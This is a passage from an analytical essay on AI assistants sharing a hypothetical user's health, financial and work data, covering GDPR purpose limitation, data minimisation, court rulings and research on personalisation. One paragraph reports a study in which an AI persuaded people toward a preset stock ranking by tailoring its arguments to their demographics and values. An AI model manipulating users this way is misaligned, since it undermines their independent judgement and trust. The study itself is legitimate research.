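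These outcomes are worthwhile, but most are savings rather than recoveries. One plausible reason for the null results is that an exchange only makes a record available, and a busy doctor may never open it. Assistants might do better because software can read every record it has access to. But some models still gave unsafe advice after receiving a person's profile, so access to the information doesn't ensure safe advice.

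### One fact or the whole record

Nearly all the benefit in Maya's running plan comes from her lithium entry, and the fitness assistant could even work from a brokered answer based on it. The assistant doesn't need to know about her spending, her job search or her sister's illness. A later section covers ways to share only what is needed, but the experiments already suggest that a small amount of information can provide much of the benefit.

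When Wu and colleagues gave models one fact about a person at a time, emotional state and mental health improved safety far more than most other facts. In a smaller test with three facts out of ten, the best three differed from case to case, and some random choices were no better than no context. They then built an agent that asks for facts one by one and stops when it has enough to answer safely. It needed 2.7 questions on average and raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77. An assistant can therefore gain much of the benefit by asking at the right moment, without a permanent connection to the person's records.

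An assistant must suspect a problem before it can ask about it. "Do you take any medication?" is a standard question on gym forms, so a fitness assistant has little excuse for omitting it. A question about a sister's medical history is much less obvious. Pooling data is most useful for finding these unexpected connections, but they are the hardest to specify in advance, so they tend to become a reason to collect everything.

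More information can also make advice worse if it is out of date. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of the risks that build up in an agent's memory, includes a case where an assistant remembers that ibuprofen worked for a user's migraines and recommends it again without checking the user's current medicines. Maya may have taken ibuprofen safely for years before she started lithium. An assistant that remembered this could be more dangerous than one with no memory, which might at least have given the usual warning about other medicines. If she stopped taking lithium but the entry stayed, the fitness assistant would keep restricting her for no reason.

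Accurate facts can also mislead a model. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless personal context can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For instance, a model that knows someone has a lithium prescription might treat a question about the maximum dose as routine, even on a day when it should prompt concern.

Knowing about a person's life also gives an assistant more influence over them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug-company stocks that were about equally good investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned beforehand. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their demographics and values, but kept the evidence and recommendation the same. In that group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared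 with 35.0% of the others, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct or trustworthy.

No ranking was right, so the extra persuasion did not lead anyone to a better decision. An assistant could use the same influence to talk Maya out of taking ibuprofen. If it wrongly concluded that she was manic, it could also persuade her that she was ill.

### Showing different sides to different people

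Maya could object to sharing even if the facts were accurate and the advice improved. In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels argued that privacy matters even when there is nothing shameful to hide. In his view, each kind of relationship is partly defined by how people behave towards each other and what they know about each other. A man may be playful with his children, businesslike with his employees and polite to his mother-in-law without deceiving any of them. Two close friends talk differently once a casual acquaintance joins them. If people could not control who had access to them and to information about them, they would lose control over which relationships they could have.

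Maya's workplace is the clearest example, because she wants her manager to treat her as a colleague, not a patient. Her companion is a subtler example. If it always takes her diagnosis into account, it may treat a good mood as a possible symptom and leave her with one less place where she can simply be happy.

Rachels was writing about relationships between people, so his argument applies most directly when another person has access to the assistant, as Maya's employer does, and less directly to a fitness program. Some users may still prefer to keep their assistants separate for other reasons. For *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026) interviewed nine early adopters of AI devices and services, who were most satisfied with sets of narrow tools they had chosen themselves. This is weak evidence of such a preference, because all nine were men and the more ambitious devices often didn't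 work at all.

The reply to Rachels is that keeping roles apart can leave a person unprotected. Victoria Climbié was eight when her great-aunt and the great-aunt's partner killed her in London in 2000. In his 2003 inquiry into the case, Lord Laming identified at least twelve occasions when the services involved could have intervened. Social workers, police and hospital staff had each seen part of what was happening to her, but nobody acted on all of it, partly because they communicated poorly.

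Unlike a child, Maya can decide who should know about her. But people in a manic episode often do not recognise that they are ill, so the reply is strong for the few weeks in which she may be unable to ask for help and much weaker for the rest of the year. If she decides while she is well what her assistants may share during an episode, she keeps much of the control that Rachels wanted to protect.

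### Whether knowledge creates a duty to act

Suppose Maya agrees to share her data and her companion finds signs of mania. Any legal duty would fall on the company that provides the companion, since software cannot owe one. In ordinary morality, people blame someone for failing to prevent harm if that person knew of the danger, could have acted without undue burden and had a relationship that made it their concern. The California Supreme Court relied on such a relationship in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) when it held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious threat to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has professional training and has examined the patient, while Maya's companion would be relying on her bank statement and rota.

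The lithium case is fairly easy by this standard, because the interaction between lithium and a low-salt diet is well established and a warning takes almost no effort. A company that had the lithium entry and still recommended a low-salt diet would be more at fault than one that had never received the entry.

Mania is harder because the evidence is uncertain. On the invented numbers in the previous section, spending and lost sleep together gave a 62% chance of an episode, so about 38% of alerts would be false. At those odds, the assistant can justifiably ask Maya how she has been sleeping or suggest that she call her doctor, but it should not block her bank card or write to her sister unless she arranged it in advance or her life is in danger.

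False alarms also do harm beyond the day they happen. Talebirad and colleagues point out that users respond to failures by narrowing or withdrawing an assistant's access to their data. If the companion accuses Maya of being manic when she is only job-hunting, she may disconnect her bank account, and the companion would then miss a real episode.

A duty to act could distort what companies collect. Some might avoid looking for warning signs so that nobody could blame them for missing one. Others might use the duty to justify gathering everything, since any record might become relevant. But a duty to use the information they already have does not imply a duty to collect more. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who favour checking advice against a user's profile, acknowledge that this means reading and keeping more personal data. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain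 under the user's control.

A company takes on more responsibility if it advertises its assistant as a safeguard. Maya's family might stop watching for early signs if they believed her companion was doing so, and if it then failed, she could be worse off than without it. The company would at least have to tell her which signs the companion can detect and what it will do when it finds them.

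## Purpose limitation: when data given for one task may be used for another

A companion that looks for early signs of mania needs Maya's bank transactions, which her money assistant collected to help her budget. Even if using them might prevent a hospital admission, the company must meet up to four conditions under the EU's GDPR and the UK's version of it. The company must have collected the data for a proper purpose. The new use must be compatible with that purpose, unless Maya consents or a specific law allows it. Health data needs a further justification, and any other company that receives the data needs its own legal basis.

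The compatibility condition applies only to data a company already holds. If Maya types "I take lithium" into her fitness assistant, the health company has not reused any data, and the fitness company has collected a new fact directly from her. The condition is harder to apply when software transfers the fact for her.

### What counts as a purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU regulators that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, explained these words in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation*. The opinion concerned an older directive, but the GDPR kept the wording. A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which processing it includes and excludes. It is explicit if the controller, the regulator and the people concerned would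 all understand it the same way. It is legitimate only if it also complies with other law, such as employment and discrimination law.

"Supporting your well-being" is not specific enough. Sleep, debts, friendships and work all affect well-being, so Maya could not name a fact about herself that the phrase rules out. The Working Party gave "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as examples of descriptions that are usually too vague without more detail, and well-being is at least as broad. "Reminding you to take your medicines and warning you about food or exercise that could affect them" would probably be specific enough, because Maya could tell from it that the company has no reason to read her bank statements.

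A company might object that nobody would read a list of every check its assistant performs, and the Working Party accepted that too much detail can be counterproductive. It also accepted that one overall purpose can cover several related operations. A company could therefore use "well-being" as the heading for a list of specific purposes, but not to justify activities that are only remotely related to each other. Vague wording also gives a company only limited protection, because the Working Party expected regulators to work out the real purpose from the facts, including what people would reasonably have understood. If Maya's health assistant had only ever reminded her of doses, the company would struggle to argue that she had agreed to mood monitoring.

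The Spanish data-protection regulator's guide for organisations that deploy agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), treats an AI agent as a means of carrying out processing that already has a purpose, not as a purpose in itself. If an organisation replaces the employee who books its travel with an agent that consults the same services, the processing stays the same and needs no new justification. On that reasoning, a fitness assistant that asks Maya about her medicines is doing what a human trainer would do. If it searches her mailbox for the answer instead, it adds a new kind of processing, which its provider has to justify separately.

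### When a new purpose is compatible

Article 5(1)(b) also forbids further processing that is "incompatible" with the original purposes. The Working Party thought that this double negative was deliberate and left some flexibility, so data may sometimes be used for a different purpose. Its example was a customer who orders a weekly box of organic vegetables. The retailer can obviously use her address again the following week. If it wants to give her details and purchase history to a business contact who has opened an organic butcher's shop, it has to analyse whether that is compatible.

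Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a controller deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one must consider any link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data (especially its relationship with the person), the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes. The list is open-ended and does not set how much each factor counts, though the Working Party thought that good safeguards could partly make up for a poor result on another factor.

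The EU's Court of Justice applied the factors in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer records into a test database after a technical fault and failed to delete it. The court looked for a link between the purposes that was concrete and close enough to keep the new use within customers' legitimate expectations. It indicated that fixing errors in a subscriber database was close enough to providing the subscriptions, but left the final decision to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy after the repair, however, broke a separate rule against storing data for longer than necessary. An assistant's provider could probably use the same argument to copy Maya's schedule while it repairs faulty reminders. The argument would be much weaker for a new feature she never requested.

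### Health data and the company that receives it

Even when the new purpose is compatible, Article 9 prohibits a company from processing health data, or any other special category data, unless one of ten exceptions applies. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. The entry "takes lithium" is therefore health data even if it doesn't mention bipolar disorder.

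The court had already held in a 2022 case that the stricter protection covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. A Lithuanian official's published declaration of interests named his partner, from which readers could deduce his sexual orientation. *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) takes the same approach. It was drawn up by the committee for Convention 108, the 1981 data-protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU. According to the draft, combining apparently ordinary data can amount to processing special category data even if nobody set out to collect any. Maya's bank statement is mostly ordinary data while her money assistant sorts it into rent and groceries, but once software examines it for signs of mania, it becomes health data for that purpose.

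Four of the exceptions could matter to Maya. The fitness company may rely on her explicit consent. An employer may process health data where employment law requires it. A health professional bound by secrecy may use health data to provide care. Anyone may use it to protect a person's vital interests if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. There is no exception for performing a contract, so the fitness company cannot rely on Maya's subscription to justify knowing about her medicines. In practice it needs her explicit consent (a later section covers what makes consent valid).

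The receiving company also needs one of the ordinary legal bases in Article 6, such as consent, a contract with Maya or a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. A recital to the GDPR suggests that a controller whose new use is compatible needs no separate basis for it. Lawyers disagree about how widely this applies, but it is little help to a second company, which decides for itself why it wants the data. That company must also tell Maya what it received and from where, normally within a month. The original company must tell her about the new purpose before the further processing starts, as the AEPD reminds controllers.

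### Three flows from Maya's data

The table applies the five factors to three transfers that Maya has not agreed to.

| Factor | Lithium to the fitness assistant | Spending to the health assistant | Diagnosis to the work assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since both concern taking lithium safely | Weak, since budgeting has little to do with detecting mania | None |
| Context of collection | Confidential, though people often tell trainers about medicines | A financial service, where few would expect health monitoring | Confidential, and the recipient has power over her |
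| Nature of the data | Health data | Mostly ordinary, until software uses it to assess her health | Health data |
| Likely consequences | Safer advice, but a risk of other uses | Earlier help, but also false alarms | A lost promotion or altered treatment at work |
| Possible safeguards | One entry, for one use | A simple alert that she can switch off | Little that helps once a manager knows |
| Likely result | Arguably compatible | Probably incompatible | Incompatible |

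The lithium flow fits the compatibility factors best, but Article 9 still requires the company behind the fitness assistant to ask her. If she agrees to the new purpose, her consent replaces the compatibility test, and the factors then mainly help the company decide what to put in the request. The request should name the one entry and the one use, and it should exclude advertising, which would be a different purpose with no comparable link.

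A company that ran both assistants would still need to justify using a medication schedule in a fitness plan, even if the data never left its servers, because Article 5 covers every further use by the same controller. The EU's Digital Markets Act also forbids large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from combining personal data from their core services with data from their other services unless the user consents.

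Sharing the spending data is harder to judge because the purpose is good and the data may give the earliest warning of mania. In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party distinguished between analysing data for general trends and analysing it to predict how particular people will behave and act on the prediction. It considered opt-in consent almost always necessary for the second. Monitoring Maya's transactions for signs of mania is plainly the second kind.

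European payments law is stricter still. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a company that reads a customer's bank account on her behalf may use the data only for the account service she has explicitly requested. If Maya asked for a budget, the money assistant's provider could not screen her for illness unless she asked for that too.

The rule only requires the company to ask her, and it can do so months earlier, when she is well. This makes the rule less perverse than it may seem when a burst of spending could ruin her. The exception for vital interests will rarely substitute for her consent, because a person can be manic and unwise with money while still legally capable of consenting. By the time she is incapable, emergency care is likely to help her more than an analysis of her card payments.

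The diagnosis flow fails on every factor. Better encryption would not fix this, because the harm comes from the employer learning the diagnosis at all. Employment law sometimes allows an employer to use health information. If Maya asks to come off night shifts on medical grounds, her employer may have a duty to adjust her hours and may process the information it needs to do so. It could get that information from an occupational physician, who would see the diagnosis under a duty of secrecy and report only that she should not work nights. Neither arrangement would justify letting the work assistant search her health records.

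### Reuse by insurers

General Motors' handling of driving data shows what can happen when nobody stops data collected for one purpose from being used for another. In 2024 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on Kenn Dahl, a driver near Seattle whose car insurance had risen by 21%. When he asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file, it listed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in their Chevrolet, with times, distances and instances of hard braking. The data came from General Motors, which had promoted its Smart Driver feature as a way for customers to assess their own driving.

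The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that General Motors had collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, enrolled customers through a misleading process, and sold data to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers then used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover. General Motors settled, and in January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bans the company from giving location and driving-behaviour data to such agencies for five years. The company must also obtain express consent before it collects most data from connected vehicles.

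This would have been an easy case under Article 6(4). The data was used both to help customers drive better and to help insurers charge them more. Both uses concern driving, but the second works against the people who supplied the data, and few of them would have expected it. American federal law has no general purpose limitation rule, so the FTC relied on its power over unfair and deceptive practices. That approach depends heavily on what a company told its customers, so a company that disclosed the sale prominently might have been harder to challenge.

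Much the same could happen to Maya's exercise record. Her fitness assistant collects heart rate and sleep data to plan her training, and a life insurer would value both. Dahl's file also illustrates the third-party problem, because it included his wife's trips.

California's privacy law comes closer to the European rule. It restricts businesses from using personal information in ways that are inconsistent with consumers' reasonable expectations. The National Law Review's *The BR Privacy & Security Download* (2026) explains this restriction in its account of an investigation by the state's attorney general, who asked retailers, grocers and hotels whether they used shopping history, browsing and location to set individual prices. The regulations under the law direct businesses to consider their relationship with the consumer, the type of information, its source, the clarity of their disclosures,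 and how obvious it is that other companies are involved. A business needs consent for any use outside what consumers would reasonably expect.

A European controller starts from the purpose it wrote down and considers people's expectations as part of the context. In California, expectations are central, so a business gains less from stating a broad purpose in a policy that people don't read. Maya would reasonably expect a running coach to ask about her medicines, but she would not expect her employer to receive her diagnosis. Expectations change with practice, however, while the purpose a company wrote down at the start stays the same. If every popular assistant pools its data by default for five years, people will come to expect pooling, and a test based on expectations alone would then permit it.

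### Training a model on the data

Companies can also use conversations to train later versions of a model. This training benefits the developer and future users much more than the person who supplied the data, and it is hard to reverse.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, reports that several of these companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The companies committed not to do so after what the DPC calls extensive engagement. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and says it "is not compliant with the GDPR".

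That position protects the private message from Maya's sister. It also seems to cover information drawn from the message, since the planned training would have used data extracted through interactions with an agent. A summary such as "the user's sister is ill" would presumably count. This matters because Google, for example, trains partly on such summaries but not directly on the Gmail inbox.

The Data Protection Commission is less absolute about health data. It says companies may train on special category data only if they comply fully with the GDPR, and that several have committed not to use it. Maya's chats about her lithium are therefore less protected than her sister's message, at least where a company has made no such commitment. She can opt out of training, but she has to find the setting.

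The statement deals only with training. It leaves open whether Maya's companion may read her sister's message to answer a question, although the regulator says that access to private messages raises significant issues for people in the sister's position. It is also not a formal decision with reasons that a court could review. It names no companies and announces no fines, so its effect depends on whether the regulator checks that the companies do what they promised.

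Article 5(1)(b) treats statistical use as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. A developer might argue that training qualifies because a model learns patterns from many people. But under a recital to the GDPR, statistical results should not support measures or decisions about a particular person, and developers build personal assistants to advise particular people. Regulators elsewhere also apply purpose limitation to training. The *Resolution on the Collection, Use and Disclosure of Personal Data* (2025) from the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data-protection authorities, includes purpose specification and use limitation among its principles for training data, and states that even public data needs a lawful basis.

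Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that these rules are too narrow because they protect the data used to train a model but not the trained model. They imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and medical records for research. The researchers train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a person's voice. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on recordings of applicants' phone calls. If the model contains only anonymous data, the GDPR does not restrict the sale. The GDPR does apply when the insurer assesses an applicant, but applicants who refuse consent may be unable to get insurance.

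Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore propose that developers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model, even on anonymous data, would have to prove what those purposes were. They want this rule because the people at risk are mostly not the patients who volunteered their data. Maya might never have given the hospital any data, yet an insurer could still use the hospital's model to detect an illness in her voice.

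The European Data Protection Board has since narrowed the gap a little. In a December 2024 opinion, it said that regulators must examine case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it is. That would bring some sales of models within the GDPR, but not the sale of a model that is anonymous.

The proposal works well for the hospital's model, which has one recognisable purpose. It is much harder to apply to the general language models behind most assistants, because their training text comes from millions of sources written for many different reasons. A strict reading would prevent developers from training such models. If developers could declare "general assistance" as the purpose, the rule would have the same weakness as "supporting your well-being". The proposal is also stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because it requires the use to follow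 the original purpose and has no equivalent of the compatibility test.

### Whether agents have outgrown the principle

Mark Fenwick, Paulius Jurcys and Timo Minssen argue in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026) that agents that pursue open-ended goals and revise their own plans violate the assumptions behind the GDPR and California's privacy law. They think consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine beforehand what an autonomous agent will set out to do. They add that the line between personal and non-personal data, which decides whether the law applies at all, collapses when a system draws on so much context.

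Part of this argument rests on a confusion between the controller's purpose and the agent's individual steps. Data-protection law concerns the purpose, which a controller can state without predicting every step. A company can decide that its agent will check fitness plans against medicines without knowing which web pages the agent will consult. It can also decide which sources the agent may open. If it releases an agent that may read anything for any reason, the indeterminacy results from its own design choice. The AEPD's description of agents as means supports this reply, but its guide covers organisations that use agents and expressly excludes domestic use, which makes up much of Maya's case.

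Purpose limitation seems harder to apply to a general companion, because nobody can list its uses in advance. One solution is to take the purpose from each request, so that when Maya asks for help with her budget, the companion uses only the data that task needs. This could work for data the companion looks up while answering, but it does not justify saving data between requests, when there is no task that needs it. If the companion stores her diagnosis in case it becomes useful, that storage has no specified purpose, and the Federal Constitutional Court objected to the same kind of storage by the state in 1983.

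According to A&O Shearman's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Spanish guide recommends dividing an agent's memory into compartments and setting retention periods. The guide's example is a customer-service agent that keeps past complaints to improve its answers. The organisation has to ask whether the agent needs to store personal data about those customers, and whether it may use one customer's data when helping another. A consumer companion could keep Maya's medicines in a compartment that it uses only for health and fitness questions. Somebody would still have to decide what goes in each compartment, and a remark such as "the night shifts are making me ill" belongs under both work and health.

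The Council of Europe draft accepts more of the critics' account of the problem. It describes purpose limitation as "increasingly difficult to operationalise" when systems combine data from phones, wearables and connected services and keep adapting to the user. It therefore interprets the principle more broadly, to cover inferences and predictions as well as the original data. It also says that a risk assessment does not make processing lawful, and that some uses should not begin. In Maya's case, the company would need a separate purpose for the inference "possibly manic", even if it already had a valid purpose for every transaction behind it.

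The draft also acknowledges that safety monitoring in a companion requires access to conversations, which undermines the privacy that users expect. This conflict affects her directly. The draft states that protecting people's rights should have priority when a trade-off puts those rights at significant risk. This gives limited guidance in her case, because the law recognises both her interest in health, which monitoring protects, and her interest in privacy, which it reduces.

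The committee was still drafting the guidelines at its summer 2026 meeting, as the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026) records. PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reported in September that formal adoption was planned for November. Even once adopted, the guidelines would not add to the treaty's binding rules.

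Data-protection authorities have supported the existing principles. The Global Privacy Assembly adopted a resolution on agentic AI at its November 2026 meeting in Brussels. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports that the resolution, sponsored by Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, restates that data-protection obligations apply to these systems and stresses human oversight. It also reports that more than 200 representatives of authorities from 80 countries took part in the closed sessions. This agreement makes it unlikely that regulators will treat agents as exempt. It is weaker evidence that the principles work, since authorities that enforce a law have an obvious reason to say that it still applies.

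The UK's regulator, the ICO, has taken a similar position on advertising. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the ICO concluded, in a document open for consultation, that language models and agents create no new data-protection obligations for advertising but change how organisations must meet the existing ones. An assistant that recommended products based on Maya's lithium would therefore be subject to the existing rules on profiling and special category data.

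Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that regulators enforce data-protection law too little, an objection both sides have to answer. A purpose test that works in theory will not protect Maya if nobody checks what her companion retrieved. The Irish commitments show that a regulator can change companies' plans, but it is still unclear how anyone outside the companies will verify those commitments.

### Changes to the law

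EU lawmakers are considering the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Council's position would keep the present definition of personal data, clarify when organisations have a lawful basis to use such data for AI, and define scientific research, with limited exemptions from some duties. Talks with the European Parliament could not start until Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not done by late November.

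None of these changes would replace the five compatibility factors. The change that could affect Maya most is a new exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems. The Council wants to attach safeguards to it. In the Commission's version, developers would have to try to keep sensitive data out and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to stop the data from influencing the system's output. An exception on those terms would excuse a developer whose filters missed some mentions of lithium, but it would not allow an assistant to deliberately use information about Maya's lithium without her consent.

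The UK has already changed its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which keeps the five factors but makes clear that a new use is not lawful merely because it is compatible. The Act also requires compatibility to be judged against the purpose for which the particular controller collected the data, whether from the person or from someone else. A fitness company that receives Maya's lithium entry from her health assistant must therefore state its own purpose and keep to it.

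More controversially, the Act lists uses that count as compatible even if no one weighs the factors. They include responding to emergencies, detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. An adult counts as vulnerable if the controller has reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and cannot protect herself because of those needs. Maya might meet that description during a severe manic episode, but not in an ordinary week of night shifts and job interviews.

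Even then, the company would need a separate justification for using health data. If it originally collected her transactions on the basis of consent, it could rely on the safeguarding rule only if it could not reasonably be expected to get her consent to the new use. That would be hard to show if the company had known about her diagnosis for a year and had talked to her every day.

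## Data minimisation: how little each assistant needs to know

Suppose Maya agrees to let her fitness assistant check its plans against her medicines. Her agreement sets the purpose, but the company still has to decide which data to fetch. Her health assistant holds her diagnosis, a record that she takes lithium, her blood tests, her missed doses and perhaps years of conversations. Much of this has some connection with exercise, but data minimisation limits how much of it the fitness assistant may receive.

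### What Article 5(1)(c) requires

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) treats these as three separate requirements. Data is relevant if it has a bearing on the purpose. The paper gives the example of an online shop that asks for a date of birth to recommend products, which would probably fail this requirement. Data is limited to what is necessary if the controller could not get similarly good results with less.

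Sharing too little data can fail the requirement that data be "adequate". Biega and colleagues point out that leaving data out can make a result less accurate, so a controller may have to process more data to achieve its purpose. A fitness company that promises to check Maya's plan against her medicines, but fetches only her age and weight, has inadequate data for that purpose. This doesn't entitle the company to her record without her explicit consent. If she refuses, it can drop the promise and tell her that the plan doesn't take her medicines into account.

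All three requirements depend on the stated purpose, so minimisation would exclude almost no data if the purpose were as vague as "supporting your well-being".

### The ruling in Schrems v Meta

The EU's Court of Justice applied the data minimisation principle to large-scale pooling of data in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided on 4 October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had accepted Facebook's 2018 terms of service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024), he said he then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events. Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether a platform could use all the personal data it held for targeted advertising.

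The EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR forbids a controller to aggregate and analyse personal data for targeted advertising if it sets no time limit and treats all types of data alike (official notice, EUR-Lex, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, 2024). The rule applies whether the data came from the user or from third parties, and whether the company collected it on its own platform or elsewhere. Meta responded that it does not use special category data to personalise advertisements, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*.

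The ruling concerns advertising, while Maya wants advice from her assistants, so it does not settle her case. But Article 5(1)(c) applies to every purpose, and a companion that keeps everything indefinitely and searches all of it for each request also makes no distinction by time or type. The court did not set a maximum period or list the permitted data, so a provider would have to set its own limits. For example, it could delete Maya's card payments after three months and keep her lithium entry for as long as she takes the drug.

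The court also held that mentioning one's sexual orientation at a public panel discussion does not authorise a platform to process other data about it for personalised advertising. By the same reasoning, if Maya spoke about bipolar disorder on a podcast, an advertiser could not treat that as permission to go through her prescriptions.

### A formula for what is necessary

The phrase "limited to what is necessary" can be written as an optimisation problem. Let S be a set of facts that the health assistant could share, c(S) the sensitivity of that set, and U(S) the usefulness of the resulting advice. The health assistant should choose the S that makes

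c(S) as small as possible, subject to U(S) ≥ U(all) − ε,

where U(all) is the usefulness of sharing everything and ε is the loss of usefulness that Maya is willing to tolerate.

The following scores for her fitness plan are invented. With ε = 0.02, the plan must score at least 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

| What the fitness assistant receives | Usefulness | Reaches 0.93? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
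| Nothing | 0.60 | No | None |
| Dietary and drug warnings only | 0.94 | Yes | Moderate |
| Whole health record | 0.95 | Yes | High |

The health assistant should send only the warnings, because they are the least sensitive option that reaches the threshold. It might warn the fitness assistant to keep Maya's salt and fluid intake steady and not to suggest ibuprofen. Sending the whole record would add 0.01, perhaps because it mentions an old ankle injury.

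The result depends heavily on ε. If Maya tolerated a loss of only 0.005, the threshold would rise to 0.945 and the whole record would become "necessary". If she tolerated 0.35, sharing nothing would be enough. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a system with separate modes that prioritise usefulness or privacy, which in effect lets the user choose a large or small tolerance. Letting the user choose is reasonable for a holiday itinerary but less so for drug safety, because a loss of 0.01 could mean either slightly worse stretching exercises in every plan or one dangerous plan in a hundred. A sensible rule would first exclude any set of facts that leaves the plan unsafe, then apply the formula to the rest.

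*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to select records from a user's history, with two differences. It compares each selection with the best one available instead of with the full set, because additional history can make an answer worse, as an outdated note about ibuprofen could for Maya. It also scores a selection higher when the model has less text to read, but length is a poor measure of sensitivity. The word "lithium" would score better than a list of warnings because it is shorter, though it reveals much more.

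### From film ratings to prompts

Biega and colleagues used recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on past behaviour, to test how much data personalisation needs. From about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, they selected 30% and hid most of their ratings. Limiting the system to 15 ratings for each of these people removed 79% of their available data on average, and limiting it to one removed 99%.

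One algorithm, which represents each person's taste with 30 numbers, scored 0.793 for ranking films (where 1 is perfect), whether it used all of a person's ratings or just one chosen at random. The other, which looks for people with similar tastes, scored 0.777 with all the ratings, 0.762 with 15 chosen at random and 0.681 with one. Both had already learned from the complete ratings of the other 70% of people, so the experiment shows that a system can work with little data from a new user after collecting a lot from everyone else.

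The averages also hid large losses for some people. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish a global standard, which requires the average loss to stay small, from a per-user standard, which requires each person's loss to stay small. The distinction matters for Maya because a fitness company could show that its plans are about as good on average without any medical information, simply because few of its customers take lithium.

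Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, looked for the smallest part of each person's viewing or listening history that preserved a set share of recommendation quality. When they required 98% of the original quality, the best methods reduced histories to between 49% and 67% of their original size for one recommendation model and between 16% and 49% for another, depending on the dataset. When they required 100%, the first model needed at least 97.8% of the data and the second at least 88%.

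A company can therefore make nearly all its data "necessary" by refusing any loss of quality, or by choosing a model that needs more data. Leysen and colleagues similarly conclude that such technical choices effectively define necessity and make the legal rule hard to enforce consistently. A regulator would need to ask the company to justify its model and its quality threshold as well as its list of data.

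*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) later applied the idea to language models, using real user messages that contained personal details. For each detail, the software could keep it, replace it with something vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S."), or delete it. The software started with the most heavily censored version of the message and gradually restored information until another model judged the answer to be as good as the answer to the original message.

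For GPT-5, the search deleted 85.7% of the details, made 8.6% vaguer and kept 5.7%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it could delete only 19.3% and had to keep 69.7%. More capable models seem better at filling in missing details. Maya therefore faces an awkward choice, because a small model that can run on her phone needs more of her data than a large one, which usually runs on a company's servers.

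The 85.7% figure probably overstates how much an assistant could remove from a health record. The details included names, email addresses, places and employers, and the software put the originals back into the answer before the judge saw it. A letter can be just as good if the model writes "[NAME1]" and the phone fills in "Maya" afterwards, but replacing "lithium" with "[MEDICINE1]" would remove the fact that the fitness plan depends on.

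The search is also impractical in ordinary use, because it compares the answer to each shortened message with the answer to the complete one. Maya's phone would have to send everything before it could find out what it could withhold. Zhou and colleagues therefore asked models to predict the minimum directly. The models mostly disclosed more than the search had found necessary, often because they made a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it.

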